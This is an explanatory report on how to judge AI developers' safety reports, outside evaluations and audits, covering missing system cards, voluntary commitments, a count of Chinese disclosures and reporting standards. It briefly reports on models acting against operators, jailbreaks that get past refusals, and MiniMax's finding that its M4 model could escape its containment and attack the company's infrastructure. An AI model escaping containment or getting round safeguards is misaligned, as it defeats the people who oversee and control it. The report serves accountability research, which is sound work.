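# Judging an AI developer's safety documentation: company evaluations, outside audits and missing reports

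## What safety reports, evaluations and audits are

Companies that develop AI models test them for dangerous abilities and for weak protection against misuse. These tests are called safety evaluations, and they measure what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do when that is relevant to harm. A safety report is a developer's public document of safety findings about a named model. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, Google DeepMind often uses "model card", and Meta called the one for its Muse Spark model a "Safety & Preparedness Report". Some safety reports are more than a hundred pages long. Other developers release models without a safety report.

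Most of the debate concerns frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A frontier developer trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends one, for instance by training it further or giving it new tools. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not count. Because the threshold rises as the best models improve, a model can drop out of the category even though it can still do as much harm as before.

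How a developer releases a model also affects how much control it has over the model's use. People can use a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor requests, filter them or switch the model off. It can also set different access rules for different users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic offers its current flagship, a single underlying model, under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Safeguards are measures that reduce harmful use, either trained into the model, such as refusals, or placed around it, such as filters and account checks. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can run it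 without the developer's filters.

### The harms that evaluators test for

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy themselves, or cause societal harms such as discrimination. Current cards cover most of these risks and some others.

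Weapons evaluations are meant to show whether a model could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical agent, or could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Cyber evaluations measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software. For manipulation, Anthropic scores how effectively a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

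Loss of control is the loosest heading. It covers models that act against their operators' wishes, copy themselves, or speed up AI research so much that people can no longer supervise it properly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a category for the research risk, "AI self-improvement", alongside categories for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity. Another heading is everyday misuse, for which the Opus 5.5 card gives results on requests about illegal drugs, tracking and surveillance, child safety, mental health and elections.

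A test in any of these areas may measure ability or behaviour, and a model can look dangerous by one measure and safe by the other. For example, it may know a great deal about viruses but refuse every dangerous question about them. Anthropic therefore ran its influence-campaign test on a variant with reduced safety training, to see what the model could do when it didn't refuse.

### From model card to system card

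The safety report developed from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages, and gave worked examples for a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. The card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

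Mitchell and colleagues' main innovation was to ask developers to break performance down by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these, to show whether a model works and for whom. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had little documentation that would have warned them. The model card format spread widely enough that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) could analyse 32,000 cards.

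According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026), Meta introduced public "system cards" in 2022. Its early example was the ranking of the Instagram feed, which may depend on many models as well as on product choices and policies, so a card about any one model leaves out much of what users encounter. OpenAI later used the same name for a different kind of document, the GPT-4 System Card, which was about the model's dangers. OpenAI reported that more than fifty experts had taken part in safety assessment and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It also reported that an outside group, ARC, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and that the model probably could not do so in the setting tested.

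*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes how later safety reports developed. The card for GPT-4o added a scorecard with a risk level for each category. In the o1 card, OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound on risk, because better prompting, further training or added tools might bring out more ability. In its 124-page card for Claude 4, Anthropic explained that it had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had a dangerous level of ability with weapons. Meta's Muse Spark report gave the risk both before and after safeguards.

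By this point the company is using the document to justify its decision to release the model, which is a different purpose from a model card's. The company also gains from the release, and this is a large part of why readers want to know who else has checked its claims.

### Reports and frameworks

A result in a safety report means little without a standard to judge it by, and companies usually set that standard in a separate document, the safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, what results would trigger safeguards and who decides. It contains no results for a particular model. The testing organisation METR maintains a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and similar policies from Amazon, Microsoft, xAI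 and others.

Anthropic's biological thresholds show how the framework and the report fit together. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" capabilities if it could in effect replace the rare expert talent needed to make a new one. Three weeks later, in the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A reader could dispute where the framework draws the CB-2 line, or the report's finding that Opus 5.5 falls below it.

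A safety policy is easy to confuse with a safety report, and a company that has no report for its newest model can benefit from this by truthfully pointing to its published policy. Frameworks also change. OpenAI (2025) noted that its card for o3 and o4-mini was the first under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, so the same risk label may not mean the same thing in an older card and a newer one.

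### Four kinds of check

It matters who ran a test, and on what terms.

- A developer evaluation is a safety evaluation that the company which made the model runs and reports itself.
- A commissioned evaluation is one that an outside body runs at the developer's request, usually for pay or with special access.
- An uncommissioned evaluation is one that outsiders run without the developer's request, using public access or downloaded weights.
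- An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that is not public.

Suppose a company called Alder releases a hosted model, Alder-1, and writes in its safety report that its filters block 99% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The figure comes from a developer evaluation, in which Alder's staff wrote 1,000 such requests, sent them to the model and counted 990 blocks. Alder may have reported the count honestly, but real attackers will write different requests, and the filters may block a different share of them.

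Alder also hires a biosecurity laboratory and gives it three weeks with a version of the model whose filters are off. The laboratory finds that this version answers most of the dangerous questions, so nearly all the protection comes from the filters. Nobody could have learned this from an ordinary account. But the laboratory sees only the version Alder supplies, for as long as Alder allows. Brundage and colleagues point out that in real arrangements of this kind, developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what is published.

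Meanwhile a university group buys ordinary accounts and sends its own 1,000 requests, many in disguised wording, and 80 get through. Alder had no role in this uncommissioned evaluation, so the result is hard to dismiss. But the group cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, or whether Alder adjusted the filters during the test.

Two outside bodies have now tested Alder-1, but nobody has audited Alder. An auditor would start with the company's claims and a standard, such as Alder's own safety framework. The auditor would check whether the filters ran on all traffic from the day of launch, whether the 99% figure left out an earlier, worse round of testing, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the laboratory's findings. This would require server logs, test records, meeting minutes and interviews with staff. The auditor might discover that Alder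 had switched the filters off for its largest customers in the spring, which both outside tests could have missed even if they were flawless.

Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction. They separate evaluation, which measures properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and their audits do both. They observe that most outside assessments today use only public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. The paper sorts audits by depth into four AI Assurance Levels. Its proposals are for models whose weights stay private. If Alder had published its weights, the university group could have tested the bare model as freely as the laboratory did, but it still could not have seen the minutes.

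SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what a commissioned evaluation can achieve without being an audit. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risk, access to the model on 26 October 2026, including versions without some or all of the biological safeguards. Four days later, SecureBio reported that one early version, with the outer filters off, rarely refused a certain class of hazardous request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It took OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation (the effort to bring out the most a model can do) but kept control of its methods. It also reviewed its own work against a published standard for independent assessments. That standard covers the evaluator's conduct, whereas an audit would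 have checked OpenAI's conduct against a standard.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Publishing a safety report became a norm largely through voluntary promises. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the sixth commitment, they would publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should cover the safety evaluations they had conducted, including those of dangerous capabilities where these could be disclosed responsibly. It should also cover where the model performs too poorly to be relied on, how it affects social harms such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

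The promise covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", examples of which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. "Current" is ambiguous. If it means the frontier of July 2023, the promise covers practically every flagship model released since then. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, the promise covers only models more powerful than everything already on the market. The ambiguity does not always matter. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, it was advertising the model as ahead on common benchmarks, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged it almost certainly in scope.

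The 2023 text sets no deadline for a report. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* pointed out at the time that the text does not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the announcement does not mention open-sourcing models.

The second set of promises came on 21 May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included all seven companies from 2023, as well as xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,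 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to tell the public how they carry out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk.

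The Seoul promises apply to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so they cover a model that only equals the best. This makes them broader than the 2023 text, if that text's threshold is read as moving over time. They are vaguer about reports. Signatories reaffirmed the practice of publicly reporting capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but the text doesn't list test results that each model's report must include. A company could arguably keep most of its Seoul promises with a good framework and fairly general statements that it follows that framework.

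Both sets of commitments include some form of outside testing, but neither requires an audit. A developer that signed neither doesn't break a promise if it publishes nothing, though laws in some places now require some of what was voluntary. Someone who looks up a model may therefore find a long report from its developer, the results of an outside check, or nothing. This report explains what they can conclude in each case.

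## How to establish what a developer has published and what is missing

Before judging a safety report, a reader has to find it and check that it covers the right model. This can be difficult because developers release several models under nearly the same name, spread results over several pages and sometimes publish them weeks after launch. A reader can address this by listing every relevant document with its date and the model version it covers.

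### Taking the inventory

The inventory starts with the model's exact name and release date. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, so "GPT-5.4" in a sales contract could mean either. Release notes usually give both the name and the date. OpenAI's *Model release notes*, for example, list GPT-5.4 Thinking under that date. For an open-weight model, the best identifier is the full name of the download, because one family may come in half a dozen sizes and the developer may later release new snapshots (dated versions) of each.

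A hosted model can change while keeping its name. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI warned that its comparison figures for older models such as o3 came from the latest versions of those models and might differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. Two different scores for o3 in two cards are therefore not necessarily an error. A score is only informative with a version and a date, so the notes should include all three.

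Safety results usually turn up in one of four places:

- The launch post is mostly advertising, but it often links to the safety report.
- The technical report explains how the company built the model, and may have a safety chapter near the end.
- The model repository is the site from which people download an open-weight model. Developers commonly call its front page a "model card", even if it holds only installation instructions and benchmark scores.
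- Transparency pages collect safety documents for many models. OpenAI has a site for its system cards, and in May 2025 it also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub. There it shares a subset of its results and updates them periodically, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Since such a page changes, anyone who relies on a figure from it should save a copy.

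A document's title does not show whether it is a safety report. A safety chapter in a technical report can be one, but a "model card" does not qualify if it contains no safety findings.

Policies and outside tests belong on separate lists. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk management policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. This is a safety framework, so it belongs with the policies. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial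 techniques. A buyer may learn something from a model's score, but the score is not evidence that the developer has reported anything.

The next step is to compare each document's date with the release date. OpenAI released its deep research tool early in 2025 and published the system card weeks later, so the record looks complete today even though the first users had no system card. The date on a document may also be the date of its latest revision. An archived copy of the page, such as one from the Internet Archive, can show what was there on launch day.

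The next step is to find which variant the developer tested, which is often stated in a footnote or a paragraph on methods. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI explained that it ran its evaluations on the base model, without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour was good enough. Those figures may understate how well the finished product blocks harmful requests, and they don't show whether the filters work. Some mismatches are harder to defend. In December 2024 OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report with benchmark results for a different version from the one it had deployed, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*.

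The search has five possible results: the developer published safety results for this model by launch day, published them late, published results only for a related model, claimed to have run tests but gave no figures, or published nothing that the search could find. The entry should also include any statement by the company that no report is necessary, and the date of the search, because the result can change.

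### Four releases with gaps

The table gives the record for four well-known cases.

| Model | Released | Safety report at launch | Company's explanation | What it published later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | None | Tests done, report "forthcoming" | A model card in April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | "Not a frontier model" | Some results on its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 |
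| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None | No reply to press questions; an adviser said that xAI had run tests | A model card in August 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Only for GPT-5.4 Thinking | None specific to this model; for GPT-5, OpenAI treated results for the standard setting as a proxy | No separate card known |

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. On 2 April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. A week later, Nolan and Kahn found that it still hadn't appeared. Besides the White House and Seoul promises, Google had agreed in October 2023 to a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting of a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The spokesperson also did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although Google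 had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that companies that can't keep even these basic commitments are clearly releasing models too quickly. This doesn't quite follow from a late document. If the spokesperson was right, Google ran the tests in time and was slow only in writing them up. But for weeks customers had the model but no results, so they were no better informed than if Google had tested nothing.

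OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, but told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. There is a reasonable argument for such an exemption. A full set of tests takes time and money, and a model weaker than one the company has already tested may add little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The White House promise has a similar exemption, at least if its "current industry frontier" moves with time.

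The weakness of the argument is that OpenAI itself decided what counts as a frontier model and published nothing at launch that would have let outsiders check whether GPT-4.1 was one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project thought that the improved performance made a report more necessary, since a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. The number of users matters too. A tester at the security firm SplxAI told CyberScoop that many businesses would probably switch to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI kept comparing it with the model most popular among its business customers. His team had needed four to five hours to write instructions that worked well with the new model. He expected less specialised customers to reuse their old instructions and take on any new vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous in the sense of OpenAI's framework, but it suggests that "not a frontier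 model" is an incomplete answer for a business about to install it.

OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to its Safety Evaluations Hub, so a reader who found no safety results for the model in April 2025 would have found some in June. The hub includes only a selection of results, however, and may omit the ones the reader most wants.

xAI said even less about Grok 4. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company did not answer when asked whether a system card existed or would follow. It had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had run evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but gave no details of the results.

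This is worth recording as a claim without figures. It is better than nothing, since Hendrycks put his name to a statement that could turn out to be false. But nobody could tell from it which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them well, or whether the results called for more safeguards. A researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, raised these questions at the time. Google's statement about Gemini has the same defect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also belonged in this category for the weeks before its model card came out.

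xAI did publish something else about Grok 4 within days of the release. Users had noticed that the model searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The company explained why this happened, changed the instructions it gives the model and put the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The explanation was useful, but it concerned faults that had already come to light. A safety report would have covered what xAI found when it went looking for faults before release.

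### When the report covers a weaker variant

The gap in GPT-5.4 Pro's documentation is the easiest of the four to miss, because a search for "GPT-5.4 system card" finds the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI sold Pro to people who wanted the best possible performance on complex tasks, and published its scores on several capability benchmarks. Researchers who looked for public safety results for Pro found none.

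Whether this is a serious gap depends on what Pro is. It is probably the same model as Thinking, set up to run several lines of reasoning in parallel and pick the best answer. OpenAI has described earlier Pro versions this way. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card because the two shared a model. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that it had not rerun its safety evaluations for the parallel setting because the results for the standard setting were "strong proxies".

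This is plausible for some tests. A model that reliably refuses to give instructions for a nerve agent will probably also refuse when it drafts several answers and chooses among them. The argument is weaker for tests of ability, because extra computation is meant to raise ability. OpenAI made an exception in the 2025 GPT-5 card and ran its biological evaluations on the Pro setting, explaining that parallel computation can improve results and that the standard setting was already near the threshold for "High" capability. Readers would want to know whether the same reasons still applied to GPT-5.4.

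There is also some direct evidence that the difference between versions of a model can matter. Researchers who meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark, ran GPT-5.2 Pro by accident. It scored considerably higher than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, Pro without tools did about as well as Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers could not compare the result with any safety figure from OpenAI, because GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card of its own either.

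The same researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI hosts the model and filters dangerous requests. They objected that outsiders were left with an outdated picture of what the best available system could do, and proposed a small standing team to test such models. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had made a related objection to the missing system card for o3-pro. He argued that the term "system card" implies that more than the model matters, and that a company that decides against a full assessment should say so. This seems right, and it would take very little effort. One sentence in the GPT-5.4 card on whether OpenAI had tested Pro would have let others see what the company had decided and criticise it.

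### Counting 857 Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, took this kind of inventory of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists the developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

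SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave specific results tied to a named model, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the Reuters story. The results could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A single toxicity score therefore counts as much as a hundred-page system card, but a long description of a company's safety training doesn't count if it has no results.

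| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Remainder, which press accounts of the study don't explain | 13 | 1.5% |

Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, reported for the Russian site SecurityLab that 16 of the 31 results with a known date came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Nine were available at or before launch, which is 1.1% of all releases. The timing of the other six is unclear.

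Of the nine disclosures available by launch, only four described the model's safety behavior, and only three included tests of cyberattack or biological capabilities. Z.ai came closest to a proper assessment of these capabilities, with GLM-5.3. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such tests.

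The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release, and SemiAnalysis counted every size and snapshot separately. Suppose that Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, also makes an open-weight family in six sizes and updates each size twice, for a total of 18 releases. If Alder publishes a thorough report on the first version of the largest model and nothing else, its disclosure rate is 1 in 18, or 5.6%, when every release is counted and 100% when the family is counted as one. A rival that releases one model with one toxicity score gets 100% by either method, although Alder has told the public far more.

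In the real count, if the 857 releases belonged to families of five on average, there would be about 171 families. About 18% of them would have at least one result if all 31 results came from different families, but only about 6% would if the results came from ten families. The share of families with a result could therefore be about five times the headline figure or less than twice it, depending on how the results are distributed.

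Only nine results were disclosed by launch day, too few to cover half of all model families under any sensible way of counting them. Even if each result came from a different family, nine would be half only if the companies had released just 18 families since 2021, an average of two per company. Alibaba has released more than two generations of its Qwen models alone.

Counting snapshots is also reasonable, because an update can change how a model responds to dangerous requests, and a smaller model may refuse less reliably than the largest one in its family. A count by family would treat all of these models as documented even if the developer had tested only one. Counting every release probably makes the record look worse than it is, while counting families makes it look better. A reader who wants one fair number would do best to count only each company's flagship models and check what was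 public on launch day.

The long period also affects the result, because it includes models from 2021, two years before the White House commitments, when hardly any company published results of this kind. One would expect published results to be more common for newer models, and there is some sign of this in the figures for reasoning models, a recent type that works through a problem at length before answering. Antipov presents these models as the most noticeable gap, since 93% have no published results. But the remaining 7% or so is roughly twice the rate for all 857 releases, though still very low.

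For these reasons, the count is not a ranking of the nine companies. A breakdown by company would largely reflect how many small variants each one releases, and a developer with dozens of open-weight sizes would rank below one with a single hosted product. The 3.6% also can't be compared with an American figure unless someone applies the same rule to American firms. OpenAI's rate would drop if each dated snapshot, "mini" version and Pro setting needed its own result. It is fairer to compare flagship models, where SemiAnalysis found a real difference in tests of dangerous capabilities.

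Some Chinese developers have begun to say more about risk. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as a reason. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese lab had publicly given that reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

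In December MiniMax went further with M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model. Ma reports that MiniMax itself found M4 could break published cryptographic schemes with no previously known public attack, discover serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and escape from the closed environment meant to contain it. M4 could also attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, so the company strengthened its defences. MiniMax says it restricted some capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions.

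These are alarming results for a company to volunteer. M4 came out too late for SemiAnalysis's count. The results also show why an inventory has to be based on the developer's own documents. Someone working from the news story alone would list M4 under claims without figures, since the story gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. They would also need to find out whether MiniMax tested the public version or the unrestricted one.

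### What an empty search proves

If a careful search finds nothing, the public has no results from the developer to examine, but the developer may still have run tests. China Economic Review makes this point about the 813 releases, and there is good evidence that unpublished testing happens. CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese state, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but it has anonymised most of the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. A customer therefore often can't learn which model a bad result concerns. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, an anonymous result doesn't count, because it isn't tied to a named model.

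For a model without a report, "no public safety results found" is accurate if the writer gives the exact model, the places searched and the date. "Untested" is the wrong word, and a company could easily refute it. The date also protects the writer if the company publishes a report later. Grok 4, for example, had no system card in July 2025 but had one by that September. Whether a missing report also breaks a law depends on where the developer operates and how large it is.

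Before publishing such a finding, it is worth asking the company a few narrow questions: whether it tested this version for dangerous capabilities, who ran the tests, whether the safeguards were on, and when it will publish the results. When Fortune asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google replied on 2 April without giving a date for the report. Because that answer was on record, the reporters could point out a week later that no report had followed.

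## How to tell whether a safety report is adequate

A safety report is adequate if it contains enough for readers to check the developer's reasoning. A competent critic with no access to the company should be able to work out from the report why the company thought it could release the model, and what test result would have changed its mind. An adequate report may still describe a dangerous model or a poor set of tests, but readers can see the problem for themselves.

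The table lists ten things to look for.

| Look for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The harm, and who might cause it | A test may have little to do with any realistic attack |
| The exact version tested | The results may belong to a weaker model |
| Results with and without safeguards | An incapable model looks the same as a capable one that refuses |
| The effort that went into elicitation | A low score may reflect a half-hearted test |
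| Scores of human experts and other models | Nobody can tell whether 60% is alarming |
| The threshold, and when the developer set it | The developer can move the line after seeing the score |
| The number of trials and the uncertainty | A reassuring zero may come from twenty attempts |
| Outsiders' findings, including bad ones | The developer can quote only the flattering parts |
| The reasoning from results to release | The tests may have had no effect on the decision |
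| What the developer withheld, and why | A security precaution looks the same as an embarrassment |

A safety report should first describe the harm it is assessing, because the harm determines which tests are relevant. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI ability that would help. Their sample wording describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom laboratory technique is a major obstacle. A test of the AI's ability to troubleshoot laboratory work is clearly relevant to that group, but much less relevant to a state weapons programme, which already employs people with those skills.

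Ratings can differ between model versions that share a card. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement but placed GPT-6.2 Sol, which is covered by the same card, below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The two models have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, so a hurried reader could assume that all their ratings match.

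### Testing with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should publish tests run with the safeguards off as well as tests run with them on. Testing with the safeguards off estimates what an attacker could do after getting around them, while testing with them on gives some idea of how hard that would be. They point out that attackers can get past safeguards with jailbreaks, by training the model further through a service the developer sells, or by stealing the weights.

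The two results together lead to different decisions about release:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Low risk, probably even with open weights | Possibly fine to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous abilities found | Possibly fine as a hosted model, if the developer keeps the weights secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

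Bowen and colleagues then read what six developers had published about models mostly from 2024. Only OpenAI had reported both kinds of result in detail.

| Developer and model | Tested without safeguards | Tested with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
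| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | Briefly |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Some of the entries are less informative than they look. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers could not tell how often that version still refused. Meta publicly described its weapons testing in a single sentence, which reported no meaningful benefit to malicious actors. Meta also described some models in its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. When a model refuses part of a test of ability, its score understates what it can do.

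The researchers also tried the comparison on four hosted models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that an automatic filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Chemistry score | Dangerous requests it complied with |
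|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader needs both the knowledge and the refusal results to see that o1's safeguards mattered most and that GPT-4o's were failing. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if the reader sees only the knowledge results. The refusal results alone make o1 look no different from Claude or Gemini, although it scored considerably higher on knowledge.

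The exact figures are less reliable because the test used only 39 requests. A rate of 10–15% means that a model complied with four to six of them, and a model that complied with five could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 27%. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the three models that mostly refused, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is too large to be chance. Answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is also very different from making a weapon, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration.

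One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument, because if a model can't help with a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates for a harmless model show whether the same safeguards are likely to work on its more capable successor. They add that even a model that refuses reliably needs tests of its abilities, so that others can plan for when someone gets past the refusals. Their second point is stronger. Good evidence that a model lacks an ability largely settles whether to release it, and the refusal rates then mainly matter for the next model. But refusals can fail within a week of launch, and a report that covers only refusals doesn't show how much harm that could cause.

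Practice has improved since then, as Meta's Muse Spark report and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show.

### STREAM and the reporting of biological tests

STREAM offers a much more detailed checklist for one type of test, question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin and colleagues, from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and other institutions, proposed the standard and consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly.

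Under STREAM's rules, a score reflects only what the developer included in the single document being graded, even if a test's creators published the missing details elsewhere. The score also measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by frankly describing bad tests.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently. All three then resolved the disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The number of applicable criteria varies between tests because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test, such as those with human graders.

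| Report | Criteria at least partly met for the best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Anthropic's card was 124 pages long, so it had room for the missing items. Most of the gaps would not have been hard to fill, because each company could have copied a competitor. Reed and colleagues took the best example of each item from any of the three reports and found that these examples at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, including eight that they fully met.

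The Gemini 2.5 Pro report shows why comparison with human experts matters. Google compared the model with older Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test, but the results are still much more worrying than Google's comparison alone.

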